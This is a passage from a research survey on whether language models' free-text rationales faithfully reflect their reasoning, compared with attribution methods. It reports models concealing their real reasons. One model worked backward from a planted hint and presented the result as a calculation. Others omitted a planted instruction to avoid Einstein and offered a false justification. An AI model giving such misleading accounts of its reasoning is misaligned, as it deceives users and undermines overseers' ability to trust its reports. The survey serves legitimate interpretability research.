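Suppose the question about the restaurant scene comes with a note that a Stanford professor believes the man is giving directions, and the model switches to that answer. Its rationale might say that he is holding out his arm and that people often point when giving directions. This sounds reasonable and fits the picture, but it doesn't mention the professor's opinion.

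A working attribution over the prompt would give high scores to "professor" and "directions", which would give anyone who saw them reason to be suspicious of the answer. But the scores would not show why the words mattered. The model might have deferred to the professor's expertise, repeated an answer because it appeared in the prompt, or even taken the note as an instruction. A free-text rationale could distinguish these possibilities only if it were true.

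Barez and colleagues describe a real case where this difference matters. Researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and the model wrote a series of steps ending in 4. By tracing its internal computation, the researchers found that it had worked backward from the hint, giving a cosine the value 0.8 because this would lead to 4. Its explanation left out the hint and presented the invented number as the result of a calculation. An attribution could have highlighted the 4 in the hint, but it would not have shown that the model had worked backward.

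### Looking for false statements

Sometimes a false statement is visible in the rationale itself. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then adds up the sides using the correct length of 13 without mentioning the correction. A reader can see that the stated calculation did not produce the final answer, but not where the 13 came from.

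Most false statements about reasons are harder to spot. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a method for detecting both kinds of failure at once. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials and usually cited skills, personality and age. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time, and none of the explanations mentioned gender.

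The full method compares what changes the answer with what the explanations name:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages or genders.
2. It rewrites the question several times, each time changing or removing one concept and leaving the rest alone.
3. The model being tested answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
4. The researchers estimate how much each concept affects the answers, and how often the explanations cite it as a reason.

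They measure the effect of a concept by how far the probabilities of the possible answers move. If Q(y) is the probability of answer y for the original question and P(y) is its probability for a changed version, the effect is

Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y)),

averaged over the changed versions. This is zero if the change makes no difference. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects of the concepts and how often the explanations cite them. A score of 1 means that the two match perfectly, apart from scale, and a negative score means that explanations tend to cite the less important concepts.

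One test question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven, and the question is who is generally incompetent. Another, from a medical exam, is about the long-term treatment of a young woman who has collapsed and is refusing food.

| Model and concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
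|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: what the men were doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o: the men's wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet: the patient's mental state | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet: her vital signs | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet: her refusal of treatment | 0.10 | 0.96 |

With the original bake-sale question, GPT-4o almost always answered that it could not tell who was incompetent, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the references to wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, even though his actions were just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the model cautious about questions that mention social groups, and that its explanations left this out.

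On 30 questions about social bias, the overall scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The ranking of the models is not reliable because the uncertainty is large. For GPT-4o on the bias questions, for instance, the 90% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.86. All three models are also old. The detailed results are more useful than the scores because they show which reasons were missing and which had little effect.

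The method detects omissions more reliably than false statements. If changing a concept shifts the answer and the explanations never cite it, they have omitted something the model used. But if changing a concept has little effect, an explanation may still be right to cite it. Suppose the model follows an OR rule, so that either the patient's vital signs or her refusal of food is enough for the diagnosis. Changing only one of them leaves the diagnosis the same, so a rationale that correctly cites both will look false. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several concepts at once.

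The Einstein experiment gives clearer evidence of false statements, because the researchers knew what had changed the list. After planting the sentence about hating humans, Hao and colleagues asked each model why it had not mentioned Einstein. One model answered that he overshadows other scientists who also deserve a mention. This is very unlikely to be the real reason, since Einstein had appeared in over 99% of the lists before the researchers planted the sentence.

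Across all the lists, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the planted reason in 5.1% of its answers, Qwen3-235B in 17.9% and Qwen3-8B in 1.0%. For milder reasons, such as pseudoscientific groups' misuse of Einstein's name, the rates were higher, at 35.3% for DeepSeek-R1, 70.9% for Qwen3-235B and 14.2% for Qwen3-8B. So the models could sometimes report the planted reason, but did so much less often when it was offensive.

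The models gave these explanations after they had answered, in reply to a new question. Some chat systems remove a model's earlier reasoning before the next question, so the model can no longer read the planted sentence. In at least one case the model evidently could read it, because its explanation described an emotional instruction in its private reasoning to avoid Einstein. Whether or not a model could read the sentence, asking it to explain its answer was a poor substitute for reading the reasoning that had led to that answer.

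### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model's computation involves many processes at once, and any readable account must omit most of them. Therefore, a chain of thought might describe part of the reasoning correctly without mentioning the hint.

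For three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not acknowledge a hint that had changed the answer, which reproduced the usual result. Other tests were then applied to these supposedly unfaithful texts. In one, replacing the text with an ellipsis changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and up to 60% in one setting. By that test, the text had contributed to the answer in those cases even though it left out the hint.

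The models also answered each question many times. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 responses acknowledged it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in data tags or visual markers. For some hints, then, whether the model acknowledges the hint seems to vary from one response to the next. A user normally reads only one response, so they may not see the acknowledgment even if other responses would include it.

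Their most informative experiment separates two ways in which a hint can affect the answer. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after a particular question and chain of thought. Then

direct effect = p(with hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

The "new reasoning" is the text that the model wrote when it saw the hint, although the text never mentions the hint. The indirect effect measures this text's effect after the researchers remove the hint from the question. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was significantly different from zero for all three models on all three tasks. For Llama 3 8B, it was larger than the direct effect on two of the tasks.

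So text that omits a hint can still pass on its influence. In the restaurant example, the hint could lead the model to write an argument about giving directions, which could then lead it to the wrong answer. The argument would be part of how the model reached the answer, not just a justification for a choice it had already made. A researcher who computes an attribution by deleting the hint but leaving the reasoning in place will therefore miss the part of the hint's effect that passes through the text.

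Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint does not make the whole rationale unfaithful. It may even help an observer predict the model's other answers. But the hint is the most important part of why the model argued for the wrong answer. Whether the omission makes the rationale unfaithful or only incomplete, a reader cannot learn from it what misled the model.

### Influences nobody planted

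A more serious objection is that most of these tests find only the influences an experimenter thought to plant. A model that acknowledges every hint from a professor may still leave out the effect of a familiar name or the order of the options. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points out that the model's actual reasoning is usually unknown, so researchers judge explanations by how the outputs respond to changes. A good result therefore means only that the explanation was consistent with the model's behavior under the changes the researchers tried.

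Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models answered "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and gave reasoning for each answer. At least one argument must be wrong, and the contradiction suggests that something other than the stated comparison led to "yes", though it does not show what. The paper's own experiments tested the effects of changing ordinary prompts and revealed more cases where the reasoning did not mention important parts of the model's decision.

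Matton and colleagues also go beyond planted hints by testing every concept GPT-4o lists. But as with ConEx, GPT-4o's list is unlikely to include an influence nobody would expect. An attribution scores every word in the prompt, so it could at least suggest what a rationale has left out.

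## Testing rationales and attributions with the same measures

Researchers mostly test rationales by planting hints, and attributions by deleting words or randomizing the model. Because these tests are so different, their results cannot show which kind of explanation is more faithful, which would require a measure that applies to both.

### Deleting the words each explanation picks

The simplest approach is to ask a language model which words in its input mattered, delete them, and see how much its output changes, then repeat the test with words chosen by an attribution method. If deleting the attribution method's words changes the output more, the attribution is the more faithful explanation by this measure.

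In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) tried this with ChatGPT on 100 sentences from film reviews. ChatGPT classified each sentence as positive or negative, stated its confidence, and scored every word from −1 to 1. For a sentence praising a film's "rare combination of entertainment and education", it gave 0.75 to "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 to "rare" and to the opening word "offers", and zero to everything else.

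ChatGPT's gradients are not public, so the researchers compared these scores with those from two deletion methods. Occlusion deletes one word at a time. LIME deletes many random groups of words and fits a linear formula to the results, with one coefficient per word.

The methods did about equally well overall. When ChatGPT classified the sentence first and scored the words afterwards, its own scores and LIME's both had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.20 for occlusion. But deleting the top word changed the classification most often for occlusion, in 14% of cases, compared with 10% for LIME and 7% for ChatGPT's scores. Despite their similar overall performance, the methods differed a lot in which words they rated as important.

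Huang and colleagues suggest that the measures may be too crude to separate good explanations from bad ones, or that all three methods are mediocre. There is some evidence for the first possibility. The researchers had to rely on the confidence that ChatGPT stated in its reply, and deleting one word often left this number unchanged. ChatGPT's word scores were also coarse. Sentences averaged 18 words, but each had only about three to six different scores, depending on whether ChatGPT scored the words before or after classifying.

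Asking ChatGPT for the scores also made its classifications less accurate. It was right 92% of the time when it only had to classify, 88% when it scored the words afterwards and 85% when it scored them first. So the model behaves somewhat differently when it has to explain its answers, a problem that Herrewijnen and colleagues also raise.

In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) reached a clearer conclusion in favor of attributions. They used open models, which let them compute gradients and attention weights. For each text, they asked the model to name as many important words as human annotators had highlighted. They then masked the words and counted how often the model's label changed.

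At first the test did not work, because masking the whole input changed none of the labels that Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B gave to sentence pairs from e-SNLI. The models gave mostly the same label whatever the sentences were, and no explanation can identify the important words if none of them matter. Fayyaz and colleagues think this may explain some earlier findings, such as the conclusion of *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the type of explanation.

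They therefore trained each model on 5,000 labeled examples and repeated the test. The table gives the percentage of e-SNLI labels that changed.

| Words masked | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Highest attention weights | 43.7 | 31.3 | 29.7 |
| Largest gradients | 50.0 | 46.7 | 45.0 |
| Largest gradient × input | 41.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
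| Highlighted by people | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Chosen at random | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |

The gradient methods did much better than the models' own choices. For Mistral and Llama 3, the words that the model named mattered less than random words. This may be partly because the models sometimes named more or fewer words than they were asked for, or words that were not in the text, so the researchers may have had fewer words to mask.

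The extra training may also have made the models worse at explaining, since it taught them only to give labels. The words Llama 3 named on e-SNLI matched the words people had highlighted with an F1 score of 43 out of 100 before the training and 30 after it.

The models could already do one task well, identifying a person's medical profession from a short biography. On this task, masking the words that the original Llama 3 named changed 36.9% of its labels, while masking the words chosen by the three attribution methods changed 21.6% to 28.8%. For Mistral and Llama 2, the attribution methods still did better.

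Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, compared the words that models, an attribution method and people selected as explanations. They gave four open models film reviews in English, Danish and Italian, and news articles that might contain signs of forced labor. The attribution method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network, dividing it among the inputs to each layer. Masking the selected words reduced the probability of the correct answer by a similar amount for all three sources, and which source did best depended on the model and task.

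However, the tokens with the highest attribution scores were typically in the instructions, such as the question or the definition of a category. These scores could be accurate, because a model needs the instructions to do the task. But the focus on instructions may have put attribution at a disadvantage, because the test was about which words of the review or article mattered. Brandl and Eberle also examined only correct answers, so they did not test how well either method explains mistakes.

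These three results conflict less than they seem to. Fayyaz and colleagues found the largest advantage for gradients in models they had trained to give labels. Brandl and Eberle used unmodified models and another attribution method, and measured probabilities instead of changed labels. Huang and colleagues had no access to gradients or probabilities. A model that can already do the task may name the words important to its answer about as well as some attribution methods do, but this evidence does not support a general ranking.

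The two approaches also differ in how much computation they need. In the ChatGPT experiment, LIME took about 20 minutes per sentence, while ChatGPT wrote its own scores along with its answer. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compared the approaches on deciding whether two records describe the same thing. Established methods that test the model from outside were significantly more trustworthy than the model's own explanations, but needed far too much computation for routine use. Using the model's explanation as a first guess to guide the outside search gave explanations of comparable quality with as little as a tenth of the computation.

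Whether a test deletes words or keeps them also affects the result. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asks models to name the three most important factors in a decision from a fixed list. It removes each factor to test whether it is necessary, and keeps the factor while removing the other information to test whether it is sufficient. The models' rankings agreed only partly with either test, and their top three were not reliably the three strongest factors. If either of two factors is enough to produce the decision (an OR rule), a model that correctly names both will pass the sufficiency test and fail the necessity test.

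Some changes in output have little to do with the meaning of the deleted words. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a language model's output, and that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Deletion tests therefore need a comparison with random deletions. In the e-SNLI test, masking random words changed more than a quarter of the labels.

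A more basic limitation is that researchers can only delete words that are in the input. In the race dog example, they could delete "track" and "yard", but not the reason these words conflict. Deletion tests therefore compare ways of choosing which words to highlight. They don't evaluate the reasoning that free text can express, which is the main argument for using it.

### Comparing what drives the answer with what drives the rationale

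A free-text rationale is an output, so researchers can ask which parts of the input led the model to write it. If the answer and the rationale come from the same process, they should depend on the input in similar ways. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith developed two tests of this in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020). They trained T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, on e-SNLI and CoS-E to write an answer and a rationale together.

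Their test of robustness equivalence adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. The answer and the rationale should break down at about the same noise level. The researchers measured the quality of the rationales by how much they helped a second model find the correct answer.

For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, T5 kept answering "have fun" with a reasonable explanation up to a noise variance of 15. At 20, it gave no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Answers and rationales also got worse together across the datasets. If the rationales had stayed intact after the answers changed, this would have been good evidence that the two were not closely connected. The fact that they got worse together is much weaker evidence of a close connection, because enough noise would ruin any two outputs of the same model, including unrelated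 ones.

Their test of feature importance agreement is more specific:

1. Use gradients to find the words that matter most for the answer.
2. Hide the top 10%, 20% or 30% of these words throughout the dataset and retrain the model.
3. Check whether the rationales get worse than they do after hiding the same number of random words.
4. Repeat the test in the other direction, hiding the words that matter for the rationale and checking the answers.

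The retraining teaches the model to handle hidden words, so a worse result is less likely to be just a reaction to strange input. T5 passed in both directions on every dataset. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both properties as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful rationale. A model could rely on "hamburger" and "friends" for both outputs, and its rationale could still be wrong about how it used them.

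These tests evaluate a model as a whole. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank introduce CC-SHAP, which scores each rationale individually. It compares the input words' Shapley values for the answer with their Shapley values for the rationale.

Suppose a model reads a description of the restaurant scene, and only the words "pointing", "waitress" and "plates" affect its outputs. It answers that the man is telling the waitress who ordered the pancakes, and then writes a rationale, limited here to two words for brevity.

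1. Compute a Shapley value φⱼ for each input word j, measuring its contribution to the answer.
2. Do the same for each word of the rationale, since the model generates these one after another.
3. Divide each value by the sum of the absolute values, rⱼ = φⱼ / (|φ₁| + |φ₂| + … + |φₙ|). This turns the values into shares, so that outputs with large and small probabilities become comparable.
4. Average the shares over the words of the rationale.
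5. Compare the two lists of shares using cosine similarity, which is 1 if they have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| | "pointing" | "waitress" | "plates" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: Shapley values | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Answer: shares | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Rationale, first word: Shapley values | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Rationale, first word: shares | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
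| Rationale, second word: Shapley values | 0 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Rationale, second word: shares | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Rationale: average shares | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

To get the cosine similarity, multiply the matching shares for the answer and the rationale, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists:

(0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.3) / (√0.46 × √0.46) = 0.21 / 0.46 ≈ 0.46

The score is fairly low because the answer depended mostly on "pointing" and the rationale mostly on "waitress". A researcher can see this difference from the shares, but a test with a planted hint only shows whether the rationale mentions the hint.

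Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP and eight existing tests to 11 language models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On the three tasks they report in most detail, each model's average CC-SHAP score was between −0.21 and 0.35, so the answers and rationales generally depended on the input in quite different ways. Llama 2 and Mistral usually scored higher after training as chat models. Scores showed no clear trend with model size.

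The existing tests gave widely different results. On e-SNLI, they rated between 1% and 65% of the explanations from one Llama 2 model as faithful. GPT-2 scored 100% on two tests that reward a model for keeping its answer, and 0% on three that reward it for changing its answer. GPT-2 hardly reacted to any of the changes, so its scores depended on which reaction each test counted as faithful, not on how good its explanations were.

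In later work on three vision-language models, Parcalabescu and Frank found that answers and explanations agreed less than in language models. The image contributed more to the explanation than to the answer, especially when the model wrote a chain of thought. This fits the worry that a model may choose an answer about the restaurant scene mostly from the wording and then use the picture to justify it.

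### Training models to bring the two into line

CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example because Shapley values are slow to compute. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) made the comparison on a much larger scale by using attributions that are faster to compute. They collected about 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each answer and explanation, they computed attributions with LIME and with a version of integrated gradients. They then compared the ranking of input words for the answer with the ranking for its explanation, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

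For the 8-billion-parameter model on commonsense questions, the average correlation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with integrated gradients. The correlations were almost the same for correct and incorrect answers. But they varied a lot among the model's explanations of a single answer. With LIME, the best of five explanations averaged 0.32 and the worst 0.05.

Admoni and colleagues used this variation to train the model to prefer, for each question, the explanation with the highest correlation over the one with the lowest. On new commonsense questions, the average correlation with LIME rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and accuracy hardly changed. Training the model only to imitate the best explanations lowered the correlation to 0.11, so the contrast with bad explanations seems to have been essential.

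Models trained on one set of questions also improved on others, by about 10% to 14% with LIME. But the gains mostly did not carry over to other attribution methods. A model trained with LIME did not become much more consistent when measured with integrated gradients, or vice versa. An approximation of Shapley values gave similar results.

On the figures Admoni and colleagues give, LIME and integrated gradients have no detectable agreement about which explanations are most consistent. Out of five explanations, the two methods chose the same top one about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings would agree just as often. Admoni and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate and conclude that each method captures a different kind of importance.

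The researchers argue that the model did not simply learn to exploit quirks of one method, because the scores also improved on cosine similarity, which they had not used in training. This is weak evidence, since they computed the cosine similarity from the same attributions. An improvement on a test that uses no attributions would be better evidence, for example if the explanations acknowledged a hint more often.

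### What agreement between attributions can miss

Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that CC-SHAP, like the other tests, measures self-consistency and not faithfulness. The process that produced the rationale may still differ from the one that produced the answer. CC-SHAP also has the faults of its attribution method. For instance, Shapley values are the same for an AND rule and an OR rule, so comparing them could not show whether a rationale correctly claimed that both pieces of evidence were needed.

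CC-SHAP can be misleading when the input contains a planted hint. If the professor's note about the restaurant scene led the model both to its wrong answer and to its argument about giving directions, the word "professor" would have a large share for each. The score would then be high even though the rationale never mentions the professor, because it depends on what caused the rationale rather than on what the rationale states.

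A faithful rationale could also get a low score. To explain that the man's gesture was decisive, a model might write that he is pointing something out to the waitress. The word "waitress" in the input would help the model write that sentence even if it had not influenced the answer. So close agreement is probably not even necessary for faithfulness, though very low agreement is a good reason to look more closely.

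### Checking whether the rationale contains enough information

Sufficiency tests examine what an explanation states. Deleting all of the input except the stated words works only for highlights, so free-text rationales need a different procedure.

One test gives the rationale to a second model without the original input. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this with human-written rationales. On e-SNLI, the second model was right 97.7% of the time from the rationale alone and 98.7% with the sentences as well. On the newer version of CoS-E, the figures were 68.6% and 80.8%. People evidently write many good explanations that only make sense alongside the question. The test measures what the second model can do with a rationale, not what determined the first model's answer.

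Atanasova and colleagues came closer by turning a model's explanation into a new input for the same model. But they needed hand-written rules for each dataset, and Parcalabescu and Frank point out that these rules do not work for CoS-E.

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, found a way to apply this idea to any text. For a highlight, the relevant alternatives are other inputs that contain the same highlighted words. For free text, they are other inputs that could have the same explanation. If the explanation is sufficient, the model's output for these alternatives should match its original output. Their measure, SCSuff, lets the model generate the alternatives itself:

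1. The model answers the original question.
2. It writes an explanation.
3. Given the explanation, it generates other inputs that would fit it.
4. It answers each of these new inputs with the same task instructions.
5. The researchers compare the distribution of the new answers with that of the original answer.

For example, the model might use the rationale about people pointing when they give directions to generate scenes in which a man holds out his arm but there is no note from a professor. If it often answers differently in these scenes, the stated reasons were not enough to produce the original answer. The main advantage over tests with planted hints is that the researcher can discover that something is missing from the rationale without knowing about the note in advance.

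The result depends on which scenes the model generates. Nguyen and colleagues prove that an explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another, unless the model gives the same output for every input that fits the explanation.

Whether a rationale is sufficient can depend on the alternative scenes used to test it. Suppose the rationale is that the waitress might not know whose order is whose, and that two kinds of scene fit it. In the first, which includes the original scene, a man points at another customer, and the model always answers that he is telling her who ordered the pancakes. In the second, he points at the door, and the model always answers that he is giving directions. If all the alternatives are of the first kind, the answer about the pancakes keeps its probability of 1, and the rationale is sufficient. If half of them are of the second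 kind, the probability falls to 0.5, and the rationale is insufficient.

So whether an explanation of this kind is sufficient depends on which inputs count, and a researcher has to specify them. Researchers who use deletion tests also choose these inputs, often without saying so. When they replace the rest of a text with blanks, they are testing a highlight on inputs that are mostly blank.

Using the model's own alternatives is one reasonable choice, and Nguyen and colleagues consider it favorable to the model. Even so, they found that explanations were generally insufficient. The scores were only weakly related to model size, accuracy or the model's uncertainty about its answer, and they agreed with tests based on planted changes where both applied.

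The effect of model size differs on other measures. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found that larger and more capable models were more faithful on every measure it considered. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change, and larger models did this better. When the prompt also included rationales to guide them, the edits looked more like people's but changed the models' decisions less reliably.

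These results are compatible because finding one change that alters a decision is a different task from stating everything needed to determine the decision. A large model might correctly identify "professor" as a word whose removal would change its answer, yet leave the word out of an ordinary rationale.

A low SCSuff score does not prove that a rationale is false. The stated reasons may be real but incomplete, as with the human explanations in CoS-E that relied on the question. The model may also be bad at generating inputs that fit its explanation.

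A high score can also be misleading. If the rationale repeats the answer, the model will probably generate inputs for which that answer is correct. In the professor example, a rationale about giving directions might lead the model to generate scenes where someone is obviously showing a stranger the way. The answer would stay the same and the rationale would pass, even though the model had originally followed the professor.

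Nguyen and colleagues also found that final-token activations could predict which explanations would score highest and lowest. They suggest using this to detect insufficient explanations and improve them. Such a detector might avoid the need to generate alternative inputs each time, but it would not show what an explanation had left out.

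## Which explanation better predicts the model's behaviour?

Simulatability tests can compare free-text rationales directly with attention and gradient scores, because an observer can try to predict the model's answers from either. The explanation can be anything a person or a language model can read, even if its words don't come from the input.

An accurate explanation can help predict a model's behaviour even when the model's reasons are poor. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that reports refusing prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". If the report is accurate, an observer could predict that the model will refuse a harmless question about bomb disposal and answer a dangerous one that avoids the word.

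### Early tests with people

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked 32 undergraduates to predict the outputs of text and tabular classifiers. The text models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the tabular models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In forward simulation, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input with its output and an explanation, and predicted the output for an edited version of the input. The researchers included equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so students could not do well just by working out the right answer.

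The researchers tested LIME, three other methods and a combination of all four, but no free-text rationales. LIME raised students' accuracy on the income records by 11 points, from an average of 71%, but by only 1 point on the film reviews. Showing students a similar training example (a prototype) raised their accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points. No other improvement was statistically significant. These two results are fairly weak evidence, because the researchers made 20 comparisons and about one in 20 would pass the usual threshold by chance.

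The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how well they did in counterfactual simulation. They rated the combination among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions.

### When a rationale gives the answer away

Free-text rationales create a further problem for these tests. If the rationale about the restaurant scene says that the man wants to tell the waitress who ordered the pancakes, an observer will guess the model's answer correctly, but only because the rationale contains it.

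An explanation can give away the answer, which Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They estimate that human-written explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI. They do not consider leakage a fault, since a good explanation often makes its conclusion obvious. But leakage makes it hard to tell whether the rest of the explanation is useful.

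To correct for leakage, they trained a T5 language model as the observer and had it predict each output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer is right from the explanation alone. For each example i, let bᵢ be 1 if the observer is right with both and 0 otherwise, and let aᵢ be the same for the input alone. The score is then

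LAS₀ = average of (bᵢ − aᵢ) over the explanations that do not leak

LAS₁ = average of (bᵢ − aᵢ) over the explanations that leak

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Suppose 80 of 100 rationales leak. For these 80, the observer gets 60 right from the input alone and all 80 with the rationale, a gain of 25 percentage points. For the other 20, it gets 12 right from the input alone and 11 with the rationale, a loss of 5 points. The simple gain over all 100 is 19 points, but LAS is (25 − 5) / 2 = 10 points, because it weights the two groups equally.

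This correction can reverse a ranking. On CoS-E questions, the observer correctly predicted 92.3% of one T5 system's answers when given the system's explanations, and 90.1% of the human answers when given human explanations. But the system's LAS was −1.3, not distinguishable from zero, while the human LAS was 14.7. Another system, which wrote a separate explanation for each possible answer before choosing one, scored 10.3.

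Equal weighting is a drawback when nearly all explanations leak, because the few that don't leak count for so much. In e-SNLI, the 3% of human explanations that do not leak determine half of the human score. The T5 observer is also only a rough substitute for a person. When three of the researchers played the observer for 600 examples, their results for individual explanations correlated with T5's at only 0.29. In a separate test, crowdworkers gave higher ratings to explanations that leaked the answer, but their ratings were only weakly related to whether an explanation helped T5.

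Another way to reduce leakage is to show the observer the model's answer from the start and ask them to predict its answer to a different question. A rationale that repeats the original answer then gives the observer no new information.

### Attributions and rationales in the same test

Hong and Roth used this design to compare rationales with attributions put into words. They took 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same passage, from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that the passages do not answer. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B answered both questions and explained their answer to the first. The observer, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to the second.

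MExGen produced the attributions by changing parts of the passage and scoring their effect on the answer with approximate Shapley values. Hong and Roth inserted the highest-scoring sentence or word into a fixed template stating that the model mainly relied on it. They also tried a template with both the sentence and a word from it. In another version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the selected evidence as one fluent sentence.

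The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers that the observer predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc rationale | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
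| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Neither free-text rationales nor attribution methods were always better for predicting the model's behaviour. Chains of thought helped most, but a sentence chosen by an attribution method helped far more than a rationale the model wrote after answering.

Single words were useless for predicting the model's behaviour. For example, when the question was who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, the explanation was that the most important token was "Arthur". A full heatmap would show much more, since it scores every word, but adding the words with the second and third highest scores made little difference.

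Rewriting the sentences removed most of their benefit, probably because it removed information. For example, GPT-4o-mini's version of the sentence about the engine left out that in 1804 Arthur Woolf invented a way to reduce heating and cooling, so it would not help with a follow-up question about 1804. Hong and Roth conclude that content matters more than fluency.

Lost information cannot explain everything, though. The template with both a sentence and a word contains the whole top sentence, yet for Llama it was only about half as helpful. The observer was apparently sensitive to how the evidence was presented.

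### Information about the model or about the passage

An explanation can improve an observer's predictions because it contains information about the passage rather than the model. The prompts in Hong and Roth's appendix include both questions, the model's first answer and sometimes an explanation, but not the passage. Any explanation that quotes the passage therefore gives the observer text that is missing from the rest of the prompt.

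In one case, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought for the original question included the observation that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. From this, the observer could tell that the passage didn't answer the follow-up, and correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. This resembles leakage, except that the rationale for one question reveals the answer to another.

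Hong and Roth tested whether a random sentence from the passage would help as much as the one the attribution method ranked highest. For Llama, the random sentence added 4.5 points and the top-ranked sentence added 16.9. The attribution method therefore selected something useful, but this does not show that the sentence was useful because it revealed something about Llama.

The same question arises for chains of thought, where the evidence is clearer. Hong and Roth gave the observer one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict another model's answers. A model's own text always helped most, with an average gain of 21.5 points, but the average gain from other models' text was 19.6. About nine-tenths of the benefit therefore seems to come from task information that any of the three models could have supplied.

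The results for attributions also depend heavily on the observer. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the gain from Llama's chain of thought was still 17.9 points, but the gain from the top sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9. In another test, the researchers trained a small model to imitate the answers of each larger one, with or without its explanations. Training on chains of thought improved imitation by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. Training on top sentences lowered it by 1 point for Llama and made no difference for Mistral.

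These experiments do not settle the comparison with attention and gradients, because MExGen uses neither and a gradient method might select different sentences. They also cover only one dataset, in which each answer is either in the passage or missing from it. Quoting a sentence would probably help less with the restaurant scene, where the important reasons are unstated.

### Predicting larger and newer models

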